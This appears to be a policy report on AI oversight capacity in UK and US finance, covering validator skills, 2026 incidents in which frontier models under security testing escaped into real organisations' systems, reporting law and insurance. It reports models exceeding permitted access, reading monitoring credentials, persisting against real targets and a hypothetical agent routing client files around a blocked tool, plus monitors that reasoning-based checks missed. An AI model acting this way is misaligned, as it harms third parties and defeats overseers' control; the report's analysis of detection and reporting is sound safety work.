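
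RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), which covers discussions that the Bank of England and other British regulators held in late 2025, reports that cautious risk staff in the second line of defense and traditional validation methods were slowing the deployment of AI. This is a mildly good sign that the risk staff have authority, since they could not slow deployment if the business could ignore them. But a delay is useful only if validators spend it on tests that suit the system. If they ask a language model's supplier for the documentation that comes with a credit-scoring model, they may be holding up useful systems without finding the dangerous ones.

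Internal auditors know more about checking evidence than about models. If a department reports that it tested an agent before launch, an auditor asks for the dated results, finds out who ran the tests and looks for failures that the summary left out. Auditors could easily apply the same checks to a frontier developer's claims about its own safety tests. But they can't judge whether the tests were hard enough unless someone on the team has designed similar ones.

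### How well British firms understand their AI

The best recent data on large users of AI comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The survey received responses from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

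Of those 105 firms, 80 percent had deployed AI agents. Some 46 percent used agents that act within fixed rules, and 22 percent used agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2 percent, or about two firms, had agents that start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement. No more than 9 percent expected to let agents start payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes within a year, so the invoice agent would still be unusual in British finance. Few staff at these firms can have learned from experience how a highly autonomous agent fails.

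Nearly all the firms (94 percent) had a firmwide AI policy or set of principles, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, leakage testing or periodic reviews of their systems. Cost probably explains some of the gap. Staffing may too, because a lawyer or privacy manager can write a good policy, while monitoring needs engineers who can connect to the system and statisticians who can read the results.

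Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 77 percent of firms claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed themselves, while 24 percent claimed it for third-party systems. These are self-assessments, and a firm that understands its AI poorly may not know it. For third-party systems, 81 percent relied on contracts and the vendor's assurances. The most common governance difficulty, chosen by 54 percent, was applying model risk management to vendors' models.

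The workload is also growing. The share of systems that firms considered highly material fell from 16 percent in 2024 to about 7 percent in 2026, yet the number of such systems rose, so the total must have more than doubled. A different set of firms answered in 2024, which limits the comparison. Ten firms accounted for 43 percent of all systems in 2026, and almost half of firms had ten or fewer systems. Expertise is therefore probably concentrated in a few large institutions, and a typical firm may have nobody who works on AI oversight full time.

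### Accountable executives

Britain makes named senior managers personally answerable to regulators for their part of a firm. According to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), 84 percent of firms in the 2024 edition of the survey had an accountable person for their AI framework, and 72 percent held executive leadership accountable for uses of AI. Most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies. When three people are accountable for the same agent, each can assume that another has understood it. The trade association techUK noted that 46 percent of firms in the same edition reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used.

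In October 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn partly from its supervisory work. A few weeks later, David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability and that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what it expects of those managers (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)).

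A bank executive can be accountable for an AI system without being able to test it, but the bank needs someone on staff who knows the system well enough to say when it should be stopped. Only about a quarter of firms claimed to know their third-party AI that well.

### What the AIGP certificate teaches

The best-known personal qualification in the field is the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate, which the IAPP launched in April 2024. Its current syllabus took effect in February 2026. OpenExamPrep's candidate guide, *The AIGP Is the First Real AI Governance Credential*, describes it as a certificate for people who can turn a promise to use AI responsibly into controls, policies, documentation and monitoring.

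Candidates answer multiple-choice questions on the basics of how AI works, on laws and standards such as the EU's AI Act and ISO 42001, and on how to govern AI development and use. They don't have to test a model. A successful candidate should know that a high-risk system needs human oversight, but may not know how to check whether the overseers notice errors.

That is a reasonable syllabus for someone who approves chatbots, and it gives a security engineer or validator a fairly quick way to learn the legal side. But the certificate is very weak evidence that the holder could help test a frontier model.

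### What a dangerous-capability test demands

To test whether an unreleased model could break into a company's network, testers first build a realistic copy of one, with weaknesses that a skilled attacker could find. This takes a security specialist, because a copy that is too easy or too artificial won't show whether the model could break into a real network.

Frontier testers write the software that gives the model its tools and memory, and keep improving it until further work stops raising the model's score. They have to get the best performance out of the model that an attacker could get, since weak software can make a dangerous model look harmless. This engineering is often the largest part of their job. Validators, who test a model for its intended use, seldom do it.

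If the model fails all 20 attempts, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that its true success rate is below about 14 percent. At a 14 percent success rate, an attacker who could try 100 times would almost certainly succeed. A validator would recognize the method for calculating that limit, since it is the one used for the 3,000 clean payments.

When a model fails a task, the testers also read the records of what it did to find out why. It may lack the skill, or it may have refused, run out of time, or recognized the test and held back. Telling these causes apart takes long experience with such models, and methods for catching a model that deliberately underperforms are still immature. The testers then have to report the result to people who may be eager to release the model.

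Compliance staff therefore have only some of the skills needed for frontier testing. The last column is a rough judgment because the answer depends heavily on the person.

| Skill | Who has it in an enterprise | What they would need to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a test and saying what it proves | Model validators | How to draw out a model's full ability, which could take months |
| Attacking computer systems | Security staff, who often sit outside the AI program | How to use a model as the attacker, which could take weeks |
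| Machine-learning engineering | Some validators and data scientists | Work on large language models, which could take a year or more |
| Biology and chemistry relevant to weapons | Almost nobody outside drug and chemical companies | Years of laboratory science |
| Detecting deception by a model | Almost nobody | Methods that researchers are still developing |
| Checking records and defending a finding | Validators and internal auditors | Little, apart from the technical vocabulary |

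Validators are the best prepared, and cheap coding help gives them a further advantage. Coding agents are among the types of agent that British financial firms deploy most widely, so a validator who understands experiments can hand over much of the programming. Governance officers and privacy lawyers are the least prepared for testing, but frontier developers and regulators also need people who can write workable rules and get a large organization to follow them.

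Enterprises look for somewhat different skills than frontier evaluators do. A global survey of financial firms, summarized by the law firm Burges Salmon, found strong demand for people who can explain AI and oversee it in use. It also identified a risk of "collective forgetting", in which staff lose the ability to intervene manually. These concerns apply well to a company's own AI agents. The clearest overlap with frontier work is red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and Sentinella and colleagues expect AI governance to need more of it.

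### Who moves between these jobs

No public dataset appears to follow people from compliance programs to AI developers, independent evaluators or government institutes, but a few individual careers give hints. Mike Hsu brought a bank supervisor's habits to AI evaluation when he went from running the OCC to helping write MLCommons' scheme for grading AI agents. The leaders of the best-known evaluators mostly came from AI developers instead. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to lead research at the British government's AI Security Institute. Leaders' careers are a poor guide to those of their staff, but leaders probably hire people with backgrounds like their own.

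Technology companies attract governance staff with higher pay. Kanthasamy and Jones found a median of $221,000 for technical AI governance roles in the technology sector and $205,000 for legal and compliance roles there, the highest in their survey. A raise was the most common reason respondents gave for changing jobs, cited by 71 percent. But most technology companies don't build frontier models. Cohere, one of the seven companies that Sentinella and colleagues profiled, develops its own language models and has an AI governance program, so at least one developer has people doing this work.

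A shortage of openings may limit movement into AI providers more than a shortage of candidates. Some providers scored zero on internal audit in 2025, so a bank auditor who wanted to do the same job at one of them might not have found an opening.

### Whether compliance drains talent or creates it

The argument that compliance drains talent from frontier AI oversight concerns a small number of people. If AI compliance employed 10,000 people, and 5 percent of them could test frontier models with little extra training, that would be 500 people. Without the compliance jobs, most of them would work for software companies or in other parts of a bank. If one in ten would have gone into frontier oversight, compliance would be keeping 50 testers out of it.

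Any gain comes from the other 9,500. If one in 200 of them picks up useful experience and later moves into frontier oversight, the field gains about 48 people, and the two effects nearly cancel. These numbers are invented, but they show that the net effect depends on how many technical people the programs hire and how easily the rest can move into frontier oversight. Doubling the total size of the compliance workforce would double both effects without changing which is larger.

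The available evidence suggests the drain is modest, since so many AI governance staff come from legal, privacy and compliance work. A median salary of $151,800 is unlikely to draw a leading machine-learning engineer away from a frontier developer, but it could well draw one away from a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, which outsiders rely on to check developers' claims. The risk would also grow if companies filled the technical posts that ISACA's respondents said were understaffed.

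Evidence that compliance programs widen the talent pool is limited. Professional certificates have brought more people into AI governance, but the AIGP does not teach them testing. Very few enterprises have highly autonomous agents that staff could learn on. When an engineer accepts a bank's offer, evaluators feel the loss immediately, whereas a new validator may need several years of practice before being much use to an evaluator.

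Validators are the best chance of changing this. An evaluator could take a bank's validator for six months and teach them to build agent tests. The evaluator would get someone already good at statistics and at arguing with developers, and the bank would get back an employee who could test its own agents properly, a skill it will need as it gives them more autonomy. Some validators would stay with the evaluator instead, a loss the bank would have to accept. The evaluator would have to keep the validator away from tests of any model the bank was planning to buy.

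## How AI incidents are detected and reported

Testers and validators can learn from another organization's AI failure only if somebody notices it, works out what happened and tells outsiders. Some of the best-documented failures of 2026 happened during safety testing, when AI models broke into real organizations' computer systems. The companies that built those models employ far more AI specialists than a typical bank does, yet several of the intrusions went unnoticed for months.

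### Who noticed when models broke into real systems

The models were doing cybersecurity exercises, most of which involved breaking into a made-up company's network to find a hidden piece of information. To see a model's full ability, testers switch off the safeguards that stop released models from hacking, so they depend on keeping the model away from outside systems.

The first intrusion to become public was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI models left their test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems over the weekend of July 11. Hugging Face noticed within days and described an autonomous intruder in a public notice on July 16, but it could not tell whose model it was. OpenAI did not identify the intruder as its own models until July 21, according to Tom's Hardware.

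OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff began on July 23 and reviewed 141,006 test runs. By the next day they had found three cases in which Claude had entered real organizations' systems, the earliest from April. Anthropic contacted the three organizations on July 27 and reached two, neither of which had noticed anything.

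In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to its fuller assessment published in September (Anthropic, 2026).

Irregular, an outside testing company, built the exercises in all four cases. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the instructions wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular traced intrusions by models from OpenAI, Meta and Google to the same problem. OpenAI's cases with Irregular appear to be separate from the Hugging Face breach.

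Meta learned of its case from Irregular, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, and confirmed it on August 5. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's model entered three companies' systems in May and stopped once it recognized they were real. Irregular told the developers concerned in late July, but Google confirmed its cases only on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Google had decided that the cases did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

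Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access in an exercise described in its *Incident Report* (2026). In ten of the 122 runs the report covers, agents took 19 unauthorized actions directed at real people and organizations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept harmful code, and the maintainer refused. The activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. Monitoring designed for the exercise could have raised the alarm sooner, but AISI had none.

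| Whose test | When the intrusions happened | Who noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Weekend of July 11 | The victim | July 16, and July 21 for the source |
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Anthropic, in a search of old records | July 30, and September for the fourth case |
| Meta | May | Irregular | August 5 |
| Google | May | Irregular | September 18 |
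| AISI | July 25 to 28 | AISI's security monitoring | August 4 |

Most of these discoveries followed from an earlier disclosure. Hugging Face's notice put pressure on OpenAI, whose announcement prompted Anthropic's search two days later. Anthropic then told Irregular, which is probably why Irregular warned other developers in the same week. Without the first notice, the intrusions from the spring might have stayed hidden much longer. A bank whose agent harms another company may also have evidence in its logs that nobody is looking for, as Anthropic did in June.

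### Escalation and diagnosis

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on OpenAI's own technical report to describe the warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages on a board where other agents could find them, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert that responders traced to the same board. The on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, and two weeks later agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

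The monitoring worked in this case, and staff investigated the alert, but they judged it to be minor. A company could require that a second related alert go automatically to someone authorized to stop the system. This rule would also interrupt some harmless work, and a bank would have to decide how many false alarms it could tolerate. The rule would be easier to accept for an agent that makes payments than for one that drafts memos.

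Anthropic's first explanation was partly wrong. In July it called its three cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, since the models had been told they were in a simulation and wrote in their reasoning that they believed it. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped when it realized its target was real.

Anthropic then reran the models from points partway through the original records, changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 generally continued even when given stronger evidence that its targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored finishing the task. In a simulated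 version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models.

Constantin argues that a single misconfigured test environment is "a story about supplier management". One supplier's mistake does explain why four developers had trouble at about the same time, so the four cases count as one failure. But a bank that uses one of these models has more reason to worry about the model's recklessness, which persists outside the test. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is asking the model to attack anything.

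Many companies' incident forms have one box for the cause, which staff fill in within days. In July, a company would have entered "misconfiguration" for these cases, fixed the internet connection and closed the file. A bank with full logs could repeat some of Anthropic's reruns, but it could not examine the model's internal activity as Anthropic did. It should at least leave the cause open until the model's supplier has looked at the case.

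Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the intrusions. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. A bank would be safer triggering alerts based on what an agent does, such as contacting an unknown server, regardless of the reason the agent gives.

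### Who must report, and when

Banks' reporting duties grew out of outages and cyberattacks, while the newer AI laws focus on severe harm. The table gives the main deadlines as of December 2026. New York's law takes effect later, on January 1, 2027.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 36-hour rule | Banks | A computer incident that materially disrupts the bank, or probably will | 36 hours after the bank determines this | The bank's federal regulator |
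| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware | The financial supervisor, which passes it to EU bodies |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for major disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority |
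| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident, which under the code includes a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state Office of Emergency Services |
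| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The OCC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* gives US banks 36 hours to report an incident, starting only when the bank determines that the incident is reportable. If staff spend a week deciding whether an agent's odd behavior matters, the 36 hours do not start until they decide that it is reportable. DORA, which has applied since January 2025, limits this delay by also counting from when the firm becomes aware of the incident. The firm must then send an update within 72 hours of its first report and a final report within a month of that update.

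Under DORA, a major incident usually has to affect a critical service and also pass two of several thresholds, such as affecting more than 10 percent of the service's clients or costing more than €100,000. A malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss can be enough by itself if it affects a critical service.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to the authorities. A user of such a system has to tell the provider first and then the authorities. Serious incidents include a death, serious damage to property or the environment, and a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, but DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticized many of the law's terms as vague. The article's start date was August 2, 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules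 that the high-risk category depends on, so the reporting duty may cover few systems before the end of 2027.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but is still bound by the law. The Commission has published a reporting template and made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This should make developers' lawyers somewhat less reluctant to report incidents.

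SB 53 has a much narrower trigger. Its critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if it does so in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

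None of the 2026 intrusions appears to meet this definition. Nobody reported a death or an injury, and the worst intrusion caused far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's case comes closest to the deception category, because its agents also got into the company's own systems and read credentials for its security monitoring tool. California would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and raised the risk of a catastrophe. So Google probably had no duty to report to California, and even if it had, SB 53 would not have required a public announcement.

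In a letter about the Meta case, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's office (2026) objected to this kind of gap and called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties before a more serious incident happens. A federal disclosure duty would have to be broader than the one in California's SB 53 to have caught any of these cases. It should probably also cover testing companies, because Irregular knew of the problem across several developers, but SB 53 puts the duty on the developers.

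Even reports that reach California stay mostly private. The law exempts them from public records requests, according to Sidley. The state can share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, and companies may redact what they consider trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a summary. A bank that uses an affected model might learn many months later that an incident occurred, but perhaps not which model was involved.

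### A bank's agent sends out client files

Suppose a bank with offices in New York and Frankfurt uses an AI agent to assemble client files and send them to its lawyers through an internal transfer tool. On Monday the supplier switches the agent to a new version of its underlying model. On Tuesday the transfer tool fails. The old version would have stopped and asked for help, but the new one works around the failure by uploading the files of 1,200 clients to an outside file-sharing server.

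Nothing breaks, and the lawyers get their files. At 10 a.m. on Friday, a weekly check of outgoing traffic shows the transfer, and by 4 p.m. the bank has worked out what was in the files.

The US 36-hour rule probably doesn't apply. It covers incidents that harm the confidentiality of information, but a bank has to notify its regulator only if the incident materially disrupts its operations or is likely to, and this one disrupted nothing. If the bank decided at 4 p.m. that the incident qualified, its deadline would be 4 a.m. on Sunday. Older US guidance on customer data fits better. Under it, the bank should tell its regulator as soon as possible when somebody may have gained access to sensitive customer information. State laws may also require the bank to tell the customers.

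In Frankfurt, the bank's duty to report depends on whether the incident is major. The 1,200 clients are probably too few to pass the threshold, but the loss of confidential data could meet another, and the cost of lawyers and investigators could easily exceed the €100,000 threshold. If the file service is also critical, the bank has to report. After classifying the incident as major at 4 p.m. on Friday, it must send its first report by 8 p.m. that day. EU data protection law also requires it to tell the privacy regulator by 10 a.m. on Monday, unless the exposure is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

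The AI laws add little. Assembling files is not a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, so Article 73 does not apply. SB 53 does not apply either, since the agent injured nobody. Article 55 of the AI Act might apply, because the exposure could breach a law that protects fundamental rights, but its reporting duty falls on the developer, who does not know about the files.

The supplier is also unlikely to have told the bank anything. The US rule requires a service provider to notify its bank customers when an incident disrupts a covered service for four hours or more, but FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021) exempts scheduled maintenance. The model never went down, and a planned update may well count as maintenance. Unless the contract requires notice of model changes, the bank might not know that the model changed on Monday. Its investigators could reasonably blame the broken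 transfer tool, repair it and close the case.

The developer finds out only if the bank traces the problem to the update and either chooses to tell the developer or is required to by contract. The developer may have no record of its own, because many large customers forbid suppliers to keep their data. The EU's AI Office would hear of the incident only if the developer then judged it serious enough to report, and California's authorities would almost certainly never hear of it.

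Other banks would probably not hear about the incident either. Supervisors keep individual reports confidential, and EU bodies publish yearly figures without names, so the case would only be counted in a total. The bank could warn others through FS-ISAC, an industry group in which financial firms share information about cyber threats. But members mostly share information about attackers, and this incident didn't involve one.

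When banks don't report incidents to the developer, later incidents are harder to recognize. Suppose the new version of a model causes a similar incident in one deployment out of 500 each month. A bank with 125 deployed agents has about a 22 percent chance of seeing even one case in a month, and a single case looks like bad luck. If every case were reported, a developer with 50,000 deployments would see about 100 a month and could easily tell that they began with the update.

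Incident reports would be more useful if every bank had to give the name and version of the AI model involved and the date it last changed. A supervisor could then match two reports from the same week that involve the same model and ask the developer about them. Supervisors already receive the reports, so this would take little extra work. It would also prompt banks that don't know which version they use to find out.

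### What the public databases contain

Researchers who count AI incidents rely mostly on public databases, which draw on press reports. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that collects news stories and uses AI to summarize them. The European Commission wants incident reports under Article 73 of the EU AI Act to align with this monitor, according to the Commission's page on the draft guidance.

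The OECD's monitor is quick and covers many countries, but its entries contain errors that a human editor would probably catch. One entry, *US Regulators Warn Banks of AI-Driven Cyber Risks from Anthropic Model*, covers an April 2026 meeting between US officials and bank chiefs about Anthropic's Mythos model. It names Janet Yellen as Treasury Secretary, although Scott Bessent held the post. It also calls the model "Claude Mitos", so anyone searching for "Mythos" could miss the entry.

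The monitor also has at least three entries that cover Meta's intrusion. Two have the same date but give different accounts. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) describes an incident with no damage, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions unauthorized changes to the other company's systems. A few days later, OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) combined Meta's case with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher counting entries could count Meta's case up to three times.

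Each entry is labeled as AI-generated, and careful readers can check its facts against the news stories behind it. Duplicates are fairly easy to remove by hand. Incidents that the press never hears about are a harder problem. Google's three intrusions happened in May, but a database compiled from news reports would have missed them all until September. The AI Incident Database, which has human editors and accepts submissions from the public, should contain fewer factual errors and duplicates, but it also depends mainly on incidents that are already public. The example bank's 1,200 files would probably appear in neither database.

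### What aviation does with near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding an air traffic instruction. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

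The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, controllers and mechanics now report near misses to NASA, whose analysts remove the names, warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards, and put the anonymous reports in a public database. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

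NASA has received around two million reports this way. Because people choose whether to report, the reports can't be used to measure how common a hazard is, and a rise in reports may only mean that pilots have become more conscientious. But they are useful for discovering that a hazard exists, which is what the banks and the developer in the client-files example would need.

Enterprises have no equivalent for AI. A bank usually reports a near miss to its supervisor, which can also penalize the bank, so its lawyers will advise saying as little as possible. Employees who find a flaw have no neutral body to tell and little protection if their employer objects. The laws in the table mostly require reports of actual harm or serious disruption, although DORA lets firms report significant cyber threats voluntarily. OpenAI's June 27 alert, the most useful warning anyone had, would not have been reportable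 under SB 53.

Copying the aviation system would also require adjustments. A pilot knows when two planes have come too close, but an AI near miss may exist only as a line in a log. If each of a bank's 125 agents makes two blocked requests a day, the bank has 250 near misses daily, and hardly any of them matter. The bank could report only cases where a blocked agent looked for another way to do the same thing, or where blocked requests jumped after a model update. The public version would have to leave out some details, since an account of how an agent got around a control could teach an attacker to do the same.

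From January 2027, the New York Department of Financial Services, which supervises many banks and insurers, will also house the office that receives RAISE Act reports. Members of the public will be able to report critical safety incidents to that office, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Its staff could compare a developer's report with trouble at the banks that use the same model. But the law covers only critical safety incidents, and banks may be reluctant to report near misses to a department that can fine them, much as pilots were with the FAA in 1975. The department would probably hear about more near misses if another organization collected them.

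## How customers and insurers can influence AI developers

Without a new law, a bank can ask an AI developer about its failures before signing a contract, and an insurer can ask about the bank's AI before agreeing to cover the bank. But the developer has little reason to answer unless it would lose business by refusing.

### Checking a supplier

Third-party risk management is how a firm checks its suppliers before and during a contract. In 2023 US bank regulators divided the work into planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. A bank might buy its invoice agent from a software vendor that runs it on a frontier developer's model.

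A bank buying an AI agent first decides how much harm it would suffer if the vendor failed. An agent that pays 100,000 invoices a month gets the full review. Due diligence usually starts with a long questionnaire on the vendor's finances, security, staff and own suppliers. The vendor answers with documents, such as security audit reports and sometimes an ISO 42001 certificate. The bank can check that these are current and cover the right product. The vendor mostly forwards what the developer has published about the model itself.

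The contract can make the vendor's answers binding. For critical technology services, the EU's DORA requires financial firms to obtain audit rights, notice of developments that could affect the service, and a transition period when the contract ends. US banks have to negotiate for such terms. But because the bank's contract is with the vendor, the bank has no right to audit the AI developer unless the vendor has obtained matching rights from the developer.

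Vendor contracts also cap liability at 12 months of fees, according to an opinion piece in American Banker on the new model risk guidance. If the bank pays $600,000 a year for the agent and a fault sends $5 million to the wrong accounts, the bank recovers at most 12 percent of its loss. Under Burnat and Davidson's formula, a switching cost of 1 would halve that share to 6 percent. The bank still has good reason to catch wrong payments, but less reason to collect evidence about why the vendor's product made them.

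During the contract, the bank tracks errors and outages, rechecks the vendor's documents and reads notices about new versions. It also keeps an exit plan in case the vendor fails or the developer withdraws the model. A second developer's model is a good fallback only if the bank has already tested the agent on it, because two models can produce different decisions on the same case.

### What the bank can learn about the model

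A bank that uses a model through an interface sees only what it sends and what the model returns. A good contract also gives it access to some documents.

| Subject | What the bank can usually find out | What it usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | The model's version and retirement date | What the developer changed in training, and why |
| Test results | The developer's published safety report and the bank's own tests | Unpublished results and the full records behind the report |
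| Incidents | Outages and breaches of the bank's own data | Failures at other customers and near misses at the developer |
| Safeguards | Which requests the model refuses | How often attackers get past the safeguards |

Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. That gives the bank enough time to test the replacement on stored invoices, if it has kept them along with the correct answers. These tests give the bank the best information it can get, but only about its own use of the model.

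The largest gap is in incident data. If contracts had required Google to tell customers about intrusions like those during the 2026 security tests, customers could have learned of Google's cases about seven weeks before the company confirmed them.

### What buyers ask for

Buyers have changed developers' practices on privacy. In March 2023 OpenAI stopped training its models on data that companies sent through its API, unless they opted in, and presented the change as a response to customers' feedback. Large customers also insist on security audits and uptime commitments. A bank pushes for these because it has to notify its customers after a leak, and its payments stop during an outage.

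There appears to be no public case of an enterprise customer getting a developer to change how it tests for dangerous capabilities or to delay a model. A bank would bear almost none of the harm if a stranger misused the model, but stricter safeguards might block some of its own legitimate requests. In the best-known dispute between a developer and a buyer over safety limits, the buyer wanted looser limits. In February 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

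Buyers are more likely to help with oversight of frontier risk where a failure would also hurt them. A bank has its own reason to ask whether a model works around blocked permissions, as some models did in the 2026 intrusions, because the same behavior could empty an account. The bank could reasonably ask for test results on this behavior with every new version. Its purchasing staff would then see a question about loss of control as an ordinary question about fraud.

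Customers have limited bargaining power because the market is concentrated. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80 percent of the market for enterprise access to models, as Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). A bank that spends $20 million a year with a developer whose annual revenue is $40 billion supplies 0.05 percent of that revenue. If all three developers refuse to share a test result, the bank must either accept the refusal or go without the best models.

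Two things improve the customer's position. Trout and colleagues say most companies that build applications on these models keep a backup with another provider, so leaving one developer may be easier than the market shares suggest. Banks can also act together, and EU rules allow them to pool their audits of a supplier. Thirty banks asking the same ten questions would be harder to ignore than one, and the developer would only have to answer once.

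Supervisors can influence suppliers that a single bank cannot. In November 2025 European authorities named 19 technology suppliers as critical to finance, which put them under direct oversight. That first list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all sell access to frontier models, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

### How insurers exclude AI losses

Insurers could press for safer AI through their prices and exclusions. So far, many are trying to stop covering AI risks. Most business policies never mentioned AI, so they covered its losses by default, which lawyers call "silent AI". Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was of this kind as of March 2026.

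In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording and is unrelated to the ISO behind ISO 42001, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three forms. One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to a company's products and completed work. Insurers have been asking state regulators for permission to use them.

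The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which the forms define as a system trained on data that can create content or responses (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). This wording is broad enough that if a store's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure the customer, the insurer could refuse to pay. If an employee gives the same advice after reading an AI summary, lawyers will argue about whether the harm arose from AI. In October 2026 the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

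These forms matter less for the invoice agent, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover a payment to the wrong account. The bank would claim under its crime, cyber or professional liability policy. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the market is split and that most insurers' wording still doesn't mention AI, so the bank may not know whether it is covered until it makes a claim.

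Excluding AI from an insurance policy could make a company more careful, because the company would have to bear its own losses. But the insurer would then have no reason to inspect the company's agents, and would lose any influence over safety.

### How cover could reward safer agents

A few insurers now sell policies that cover AI explicitly, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues propose a formula for pricing them. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells insurance for AI agents. The other authors include staff of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The formula is

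premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin).

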